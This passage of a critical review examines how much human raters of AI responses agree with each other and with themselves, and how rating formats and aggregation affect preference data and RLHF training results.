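If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or carelessness, experts should agree with each other more than non-experts do. MultiPref offers little evidence of this, but it covers every kind of request, and few people are experts in all of them. Safety and mental health are better tests, because mistakes there can cause serious harm and professionals have relevant training.

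The largest record of safety ratings is the *DICES Dataset* (2023), which has over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations with AI systems. Its raters came from large, varied pools rather than from a profession, and each conversation had enough raters to show the full range of opinion. Demographic factors predicted some of the disagreement. The *DICES Dataset* cautions that researchers still need ways to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. It also leaves open how many raters a conversation needs to reveal differences of opinion.

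In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. They had first practised with the scales and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session.

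Agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual threshold of 0.40 for "fair" agreement. Ratings differed most for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average distance from the mean rating was 0.14 points greater for suicide than for ADHD, a modest but statistically significant difference.

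Raters disagreed most about "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the response came from an AI and not a professional. Another rater required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of principle that further discussion could settle only if one expert gave up a defensible clinical philosophy. They may be right, since the first psychiatrist argued that an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom they might turn to. But the two raters also defined the same criterion differently, and a rubric that stated whether the reminder was compulsory might have removed much of the disagreement.

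Jafari and colleagues also take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but it can also result from some raters being stricter than others. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, though the two would never rank two responses in opposite orders. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports the same problem from an early trial with ten-point ratings, in which two good raters often used the scale differently. When raters compare two responses, their general strictness doesn't affect which one they choose. The psychiatrists' figures therefore probably overstate how often they would disagree in a pairwise choice, the usual format in RLHF.

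Training and discussion can raise agreement among experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a 2021 study of ratings of summaries in which experts began with an alpha of 0.41, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and reached 0.71 in a second round. The crowdworkers' average scores barely correlated with the experts'. They also tended to give a summary similar scores on every quality, even when it was better on some than on others. Raters can agree because they share a shortcut, so higher agreement does not make their labels more accurate.

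### Which tasks produce agreement

Several recent studies report agreement between people on narrower questions. In *Hippo* (2026), two people checked records of AI agents working on websites and gave the same verdict on 195 of 200. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), two people labelled answers as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. *EverydayBench* (2026) had people judge whether a web page supported a claim, and separately had people score work against a rubric. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far emotional-support responses soothed users, reframed their problems or endorsed their views. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well AI assistants supported users' control over their own lives.

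| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an agent's work on a website | *Hippo* | κ = 0.95 |
| Is this answer correct? | *LongSearchEval* | κ = 0.86 |
| Does this page support the claim? | *EverydayBench* | weighted κ = 0.81 |
| Does this response soothe the user? | *What Users Cannot See* | κ = 0.80 |
| Does it reframe the problem? | *What Users Cannot See* | κ = 0.69 |
| What score does this work deserve? | *EverydayBench* | κ = 0.64 |
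| Does this response endorse the user's view? | *What Users Cannot See* | κ = 0.40 |
| Which response is more helpful? (HelpSteer2) | Zhang and colleagues | weighted κ = 0.389 |
| Does this response support the user's agency? | *HumanAgencyBench* | α = 0.32 |
| Which response is better? (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | weighted κ = 0.268 |
| How good or harmful is this mental health advice? | Jafari and colleagues | ICC = 0.087–0.295 |

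The order is rough because the coefficients are not interchangeable and the agency figure compares each rater with the average of the others. Questions with a checkable answer are at the top, and overall judgments of quality are near the bottom. But the top rows come from small audits by two people, while hundreds of crowdworkers labeled the two preference datasets, so differences between the raters could explain part of the gap in agreement.

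Comparisons within one study are more convincing. The same two experts agreed far better on whether a response was soothing than on whether it endorsed the user's view, although with only 60 responses the kappa for endorsement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. In *EverydayBench*, people agreed more about whether a page supported a claim than about how many points a piece of work deserved. People can therefore agree well even in a sensitive area such as emotional support, if the question is specific enough. A preference label is instead one overall verdict, for which each rater decides how much warmth, length, accuracy and caution should count.

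### What agreement rates leave open

None of these figures show why people differ. Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons from the responses, and Jafari and colleagues asked the raters, who were psychiatrists. But each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how consistent each one was.

In the formula from Saravanan and colleagues, τ measures lasting differences between raters, and it depends heavily on how consistently each rater would repeat their own choices. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time. If each would always repeat their own choice, τ averages 0.54. If each would contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, 27% of the time, τ is zero.

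## Whether raters agree with themselves

Disagreement between raters shows a lasting difference between them only if they disagree with each other more often than each disagrees with themselves. Suppose every rater comparing responses A and B has the same mild preference and picks A 80% of the time. A rater who judges the pair twice gives the same answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two different raters also match 68% of the time, so they disagree 32% of the time even though their preferences are identical.

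If instead 80% of raters always picked A and the other 20% always picked B, two raters would still agree 68% of the time, but each rater would always repeat their own choice. A personalised model could serve both of these groups, whereas in the first population it would only learn which way each rater happened to answer.

### Answers without a settled preference

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) found evidence of non-attitudes in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, people's answers were about as weakly correlated over two years as over four. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random.

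Constructed preferences, which people work out when asked, are a milder problem because, unlike non-attitudes, they carry some information about what the person cares about. In a 1971 paper on gambling decisions, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a long shot with a bigger prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot when they valued each bet separately. This is a preference reversal, in which two ways of asking produce opposite rankings of the same options. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking to consult, so they work out an answer from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

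An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters can be only weakly committed to their own choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. In four trials per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other response, which called Lucifer a planet.

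This doesn't show that the raters would have chosen differently a second time. The explanation page did not show the two responses side by side, so raters had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice a swap. Some raters also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some form of awareness of the swaps.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored AI responses in their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI, on a scale from 0 (the example given was a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). Borderline requests are over-represented in PluriHarms by design.

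Li and colleagues treat the disagreement in their data as evidence of different values. Raters' demographic and psychological traits had a real but small influence, explaining about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. No rater judged the same request twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement would persist if they judged the requests again.

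Ghafouri and colleagues worked around this by matching prompts with similar meanings. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a matched pair if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

They also report that the median rater in PRISM was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, compared with the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures probably describe different sets of pairs, since a robustness check with the same cut-offs found that 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, close to the median. A pooled rate and a median can also differ this much on the same pairs if a few raters supply most of them. If one rater is inconsistent on 8 of 80 pairs and four others on 3 of 5 each, the pooled rate is 20% and the median is 60%.

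The larger set is poor evidence of instability. The matching was based on prompts, and PRISM's raters score several responses to the same message side by side. If the set includes those responses, many of its inconsistencies only show that raters preferred one answer to another, as the task asked them to. The same problem affects the smaller set. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the rater scored different texts.

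The PluriHarms figure needs a similar correction. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that in four of them, one request was more harmful than the other. For example, one request asked how a school records students' grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps on them. In those four pairs, raters scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher 106 times. These sensible distinctions make up 44% of the 240 apparent inconsistencies.

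Their closer analysis allows for this by counting a rater as inconsistent only if the rater scored equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, or scored the less harmful request more than 15 points above the more harmful one. By this standard, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) were inconsistent.

The three pairs they considered equivalent give the best evidence, because there only the wording should differ:

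| Pair | Mean scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their score sharply between the two wordings, but the changes went in both directions and left the average almost unchanged. Averaging across raters handles these changes well. For the reactor, the mean was almost 15 points higher with one wording, and one person scored the two versions 100 and 0. Collecting more raters would not remove a shift they share. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater who knows little about reactors might reasonably find "maximize reactor power output" less alarming than a request to ignore alarms.

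### The 44 repeated items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which one rater had given different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
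| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

It is hard to imagine a preference that would lead someone to score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. By contrast, a rater might find the answer about Kanye West balanced at one moment and evasive at another. A high score for an echo suggests that the rater had not read it or had misunderstood the task.

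The analysis included only cases where the scores differed, so these percentages don't measure how common inconsistency is. "57% non-attitudes" means 57% of those cases, not 57% of all preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the categories are their own interpretations, since a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

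They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic content as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 on subjective, value-laden or task-based content, a pattern they consider informative. But they assigned the categories using the type of content and their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so the pattern largely follows from the method. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, so there is little direct evidence about the judgments that matter most for pluralistic alignment.

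Some of the repeats may not test stability over time either. PRISM can show a rater two responses from the same model at once, and the two are occasionally identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's investments, which seems more likely to have appeared twice on one screen than in two separate conversations. A rater who has to pick one of two identical responses may score them differently just to continue the conversation.

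### Whether inconsistency changes the verdict

The most striking result in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. To identify those raters, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each rater and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores)

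A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across random requests. This does not measure self-consistency as defined here, because no item repeats. PluriHarms requests range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often give very different scores within a theme. Someone who scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity might give the same scores a month later, but would look less consistent than someone who gives all five a 90.

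They split the raters at the median of this measure, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the result changed on 17 requests when they drew only from the steadier half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less steady half. If all 150 requests were in the test, those are 11.3% and 7.3% of them. The combined 28 changes are 18.7%, so the published 18.6% appears to include both.

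Removing any half of the raters would cause some changes, since so many of the requests are borderline. Removing a random half would show how many changes to expect, and any changes beyond that number would be the effect of inconsistency.

The 13.2-point difference in mean ratings is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. Raters whose scores varied less within themes tended to judge the requests more harmful (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that ordinary averaging gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgments. But people who place most requests in a theme near 100 have less room to vary, so part of the correlation could come from how they use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

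### Inattention and better noise models

One objection is that the odd scores are just lapses of attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained distinguished clearly harmless requests from clearly harmful ones. This rules out raters who never paid attention, but not a moment's distraction somewhere in 150 ratings. They also argue that carelessness should have affected the easy items as well, and point again to the link between type of content and type of inconsistency, but that link is largely built into the categories.

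A second objection is that the findings are sound but don't require a new theory, because researchers could extend the noise models they already use. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. Standard reward modelling assumes random errors that cancel out, but errors caused by wording or presentation push many raters the same way. A richer model could include terms for those effects, and in their view designers can use behavioural science to choose the terms. This leaves much less to dispute, and both sides need data with repeated items and deliberate variations in wording, because a model can't estimate these effects from one label per rater.

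### Asking the same question again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study, participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Same response preferred again |
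|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The overall rate happens to match the one in the example of a shared 80% preference. Ignorance and indifference are less plausible explanations here, because these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. However, some of the 24 changes may not be full reversals, because a second answer of "about the same" would also count as a change.

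Strong preferences were more stable, but the samples are small. A 15-point difference between sets of 29 and 46 comparisons could easily arise by chance, and the fact that only ten people supplied them adds further uncertainty. The researchers nevertheless used the difference as a reason to test their models only on pairs that raters had marked "much better".

They also describe their reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate, but a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate. In the example where raters choose A 80% of the time, they repeat their choice 68% of the time, yet a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time because its prediction never varies. If raters were equally reliable on every pair, a repeat rate of 73.9% would allow accuracy of about 85%.

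Each rater judged answers to personal queries, so nobody else's labels could be compared with theirs. The study can therefore show instability in each rater's own labels, but not how much of the disagreement between people remains after subtracting that instability.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw certain pairs twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, mixed in with dozens of other pairs and with the patients' positions and details shuffled. In one repeated pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life, while the other would gain 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

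Overall, 52.9% of the choices on this pair went to one patient, so two people would disagree about half the time. But on average, participants picked the patient they chose more often 86.4% of the time. Someone tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure. Allowing for the spread between participants, two answers from the same person would conflict roughly 19% of the time. The formula from Saravanan and colleagues then gives a τ of about 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no lasting differences between people) to almost 1 for this pair, so most of the disagreement was between people who each leaned steadily one way.

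This is the clearest evidence against explaining all disagreement as instability. It is less clear how far it applies to RLHF, because comparing two patients on five listed features is simpler than comparing two long texts. Even on this simpler task, people were less consistent on contested pairs than on easy ones, where they repeated their usual choice at least 99% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found more instability when people took longer or found the decision harder.

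Raters can also disagree consistently because they interpret a criterion differently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of AI responses were, then scored some pairs again in reversed order after a long delay. Individual raters' scores were highly stable, but agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329. Similarity is not really a moral question, so these raters had probably settled on different ideas of what counts as similar.

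A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that research on language processing rarely reports whether raters agree with themselves. Cost is a weak reason to skip repeat tests, since in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. Twenty repeats would measure one person's consistency only to within about 20 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise for deciding whose labels to discard. Pooled over many raters, though, they would give a good estimate for the whole dataset.

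## Experiments that vary the rating scale

The form of a question can produce preference reversals, and it limits how much detail a rater can record. Some experiments take one set of answers and make it coarser before training, while others ask raters different questions. Only the second approach can show whether a scale changes how raters answer.

### How much one answer can carry

Each answer to a question with n options carries at most log2(n) bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

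| Format | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two responses, with a tie option | 3 | 1.6 |
| Five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 |
| Eight-point scale | 8 | 3 |
| Full ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.6 |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |

An answer carries the maximum information only if raters use every option equally often. A ranking also takes more work than a slider mark, because it describes four responses instead of one. A ranking of four responses carries less information than the six separate pairwise choices it replaces, because only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of those choices are consistent with a single order.

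Unreliable answers carry less information. If a rater has a settled preference but records the opposite one time in five, each choice carries only 0.28 bits about the preference, because the entropy of an 80/20 split is 0.72 bits. If a slider mark lands at random anywhere within 15 points of the rater's real opinion, it could fall on any of 31 positions, and this uncertainty removes about 5 of the slider's 6.7 bits. The remaining 1.7 bits are fewer than a perfectly reliable answer on a five-point scale would carry.

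Developers then discard some of what is left. Reducing an eight-point answer to a winner, as in the early work that Lambert describes, cuts the maximum from 3 bits to 1. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a chosen and a rejected response make training data that is easy to optimise. One variant of reward modelling keeps the strength of each preference by adding a margin m to the loss:

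loss = log(1 + exp(−(rA − rB − m)))

A developer can set a larger m for "much better" than for "slightly better", so that training pushes the two rewards further apart.

### Coarser versions of the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing such detail changes the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts concerned gender. An open model without safety training wrote the responses and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

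About three people rated each response. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, but this includes cases where the only difference was between "agree" and "strongly agree". Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group.

The researchers trained seven open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the same models' scores before this training.

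| Scale | Ratings kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | All | −0.242 |
| Three points | All | −0.225 |
| Two points | All except neutral | −0.198 |
| Five points | Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Five points | Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| Five points | One rater for each response | −0.146 |
| Five points | Only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that five-point scales are 22% more effective than binary ones, but their participants used only a five-point scale. The researchers made the three-point version by merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and made the binary version by also deleting the neutral answers. The experiment therefore measures what developers lose by simplifying existing answers. It doesn't test how people rate a response that seems neutral when they have only two options.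 The extended version of the paper (2025) acknowledges that recoding answers may change their meaning and recommends collecting ratings on each scale directly.

Even as a test of lost information, the result is ambiguous, because the five-point model may have done better by having more training pairs. DPO learns from pairs, and the extended version describes the higher-rated response as accepted and the lower-rated one as rejected. The loss ignores how far apart the ratings were, so the strength of an opinion can affect training only by determining which pairs exist. If ratings were spread evenly over the five points, 80 of every 100 pairs of ratings would differ, compared with 64 after recoding to three points. On the binary version, only 32 would have two non-neutral ratings that differ.

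The extended version states that the researchers used datasets of the same size when they compared demographic groups and training algorithms, but it gives no dataset sizes for the comparison of rating scales. A fair test would reduce the five-point dataset to the size of the binary one.

The gap between the five-point and three-point scales is also doubtful. It is 0.017, compared with 0.044 between the five-point and binary scales, yet the paper gives almost identical p-values for both gaps (0.0140 and 0.0141). One of the p-values is probably a misprint, and the caption to the results mentions a significant advantage only over the binary scale.

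### Keeping, averaging or voting

The lower half of the table compares ways of aggregating ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous responses. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement among raters contains useful information.

Dataset size matters here too, because merging the 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses leaves less than a third as many labels. If raters disagreed about toxicity as often as they did overall, the unanimous set had only about 260 responses. Training a model on 260 randomly chosen responses would show how much of the unanimous set's poor result comes from filtering out disagreement and how much from having so little data.

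Averaging is the most informative condition because, like majority voting, it leaves one label per response. It also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, the same label as three neutral ratings. Yet averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, which weakens the claim that preserving disagreement produced the improvement.

Majority voting may have done badly for a simpler reason. With three raters and five options, often no two raters agreed, and the researchers broke these ties at random. In those cases, voting amounted to picking one rater's answer, and its overall results were close to those from using one rater throughout. An average uses all three answers, so one person's error affects it less.

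A larger fall in toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents its raters better. A model that avoids every response GPT-4o-mini labels as toxic disregards the judgment of any participants who found some of those responses acceptable.

### Differences between demographic groups

Ali and colleagues also found differences between groups of raters. They write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the figure is a difference in odds. If half of women would agree that a response is toxic, the fitted model implies that about 45% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of doing so, which is equivalent to an increase from 50% to 59%. To estimate these effects, the researchers reduced the five-point answers to three points, a coarser scale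 than the one the paper recommends.

Some of these differences also appeared in the trained models. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, training on women's feedback gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' feedback gave emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' feedback gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. Changing who rated the responses therefore had about as large an effect as changing from a five-point scale to a two-point scale.

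Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberal and White participants did, but the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. Raters who find most responses emotionally aware may give a model less to learn from. GPT-4o-mini may also rate emotional awareness more like the liberal and White participants did. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4o-mini was the only judge that scored the models.

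The choice of algorithm made a larger difference than the scale. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For GRPO, they converted the five answers into rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so it could use the strength of a rating. On the same combined data for toxicity and emotional awareness, GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and DPO reduced it by 0.159. This shows that collecting detailed ratings doesn't guarantee that training will benefit from them, but it isn't evidence against detailed scales, because the algorithms differ in many other ways.

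### Scores that contradict choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether people answer differently in different formats, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Crowdworkers scored each response separately from 1 to 7, and others apparently compared the two responses, with an option to call them equal. Each format had 13 raters. The researchers combined three people's answers in each format, converted the scores into a winner or a tie, and compared the results.

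| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result on only 40.6% of pairs. By chance they would have matched on 33%, so kappa is about 0.11. On 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and on 14.2% they gave opposite winners. When both gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

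The difference in format probably doesn't explain all of the 60% inconsistency, because people using the same format also disagreed. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called the pair equal. Scoring the table in the same way gives 63.1% agreement between formats. Changing the format therefore produced no more disagreement than changing the person. Format may still have a real effect, since combining three answers should cancel some individual error, but that effect is probably much smaller than 60%.

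In a further test, people scored both responses side by side on the seven-point scale. The winners still differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see responses side by side. That may be right, but the winners might have changed just as often if new people had repeated the separate scoring.

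In their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same model gave both the scores and the choices, so differences between people could not explain the mismatches. Its scores and choices mismatched on 58% of 42,000 pairs. Ties again accounted for most of the mismatches, and the scores and choices favored opposite winners on only 9% of pairs.

The format evaluators used also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each new prompt. When people chose between these responses and those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on scores raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 5 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3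 for the one trained on choices. The large advantage of training on choices disappeared, though with 553 prompts the 0.7-point difference is too small to count as a reversal.

### The same experts in both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people both score and compare paintings. The raters were 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, the experts compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

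The experts used the scoring scale very differently, even though they could all look at reference paintings for each score level. One gave an extreme score (1 or 5) 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

Comparisons avoid such differences, and the experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Much of that gap could come from the larger amount of comparison data. For each quality, an expert gave a painting one score but compared it with about 24 others. The comparisons took 108 hours in total, and the scoring took 7.

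Converting each expert's scores into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs allows a closer comparison of the two methods. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the answers came from their scores. Direct comparisons still produced more agreement, but by a smaller margin than before the conversion. Some of the remaining difference may come from the coarse five-point scale, since an expert who gives two paintings a 4 appears to have no preference between them.

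The experts also always made their comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have affected the result. If half the experts had made their comparisons first, the study would have shown how large the effect was.

Older survey research had similar results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites a study from 2000 by McCarty and Shrum in which people who had to rank options gave more differentiated answers, and fewer extreme ones, than people who rated them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, also notes that rating responses separately makes it hard to distinguish those of similar quality.

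Scores may still be the better choice, though, for a developer with a fixed budget. One expert's scores took about half an hour to collect and gave a ranking that correlated 0.791 with the ranking from the whole panel's scores. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours, and the corresponding correlation was 0.860. In those seven hours, a developer could collect scores from about 15 experts. Zhao and colleagues used the same number of raters and the same pairs for both methods, but did not equalise the time.

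Lasting differences probably remained despite the higher agreement. When the experts saw some pairs again, they repeated their answers 78% to 93% of the time, averaging about 86%. If all five had held the same view of each pair and differed only through random slips, that average would imply unanimous answers on at least two-thirds of pairs. They were unanimous on only 42.4%, so they probably differed in taste as well, unless memory of earlier answers inflated the repeat rate.

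### How many raters a slider needs

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how the reliability of judgments of AI responses grows with the number of raters. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible responses, and randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear a synthetic voice speak them. Participants rated each response by moving a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", without seeing a number, and then picked a winner or declared a tie. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and about nine rated each response in each medium.

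The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. The reliability of an average over k raters follows from the single-rater figure ρ:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Raters per response | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

By a common convention, a reliability of 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good, though the reliability for text is still just under 0.75 with nine raters.

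These figures describe the average score. A second panel of nine similar raters would probably give a similar average, but averaging does not reduce the disagreement among the people on each panel, so pluralistic alignment would still need their individual scores.

The study also collected slider ratings and choices from the same people. For text, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.228 for the slider and 0.217 for the choices, when the analysis gave partial credit for disagreements that involved a tie. For audio, it was 0.315 and 0.157. Choices produced higher agreement for paintings, but not in this study. However, participants chose right after using the slider, so their choices may have depended on their ratings. The two alphas also measure different things, because raters can agree on the slider by recognising that one conversation went better than another, while a choice depends only on the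 difference between two responses in the same conversation.

The gap between the slider scores of the chosen and rejected responses also depended on the medium. It averaged 41.7 points for people who read the responses and 27.9 for people who listened to them. A developer who converts slider scores into choices with a fixed cut-off, such as 20 points, would therefore discard more of the listeners' preferences as ties. In both media, people favoured the response they saw or heard second. Broukhim and colleagues recommend sliders partly because an analyst can estimate this effect and subtract it from a score, whereas a single binary choice can't be adjusted.

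The text and audio panels' average scores favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would produce. Broukhim and colleagues attribute this to the medium, and a separate statistical test supports an effect that varies from prompt to prompt. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two panels that both read the text would agree. Many of the responses were probably close in quality, so those panels might also have disagreed often.

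Nine raters per response would be expensive, so the researchers looked for prompts that need fewer. Raters agreed more when GPT-4o gave the two responses to a prompt very different scores, although the correlation was modest (0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio). The researchers estimate that using two raters for those prompts and three for the rest would save about a third of the cost on the easier prompts. The drawback for anyone studying disagreement is that a controversial response would get only two raters if GPT-4o scored it very differently from the other response.

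### Better measurement or a narrower question

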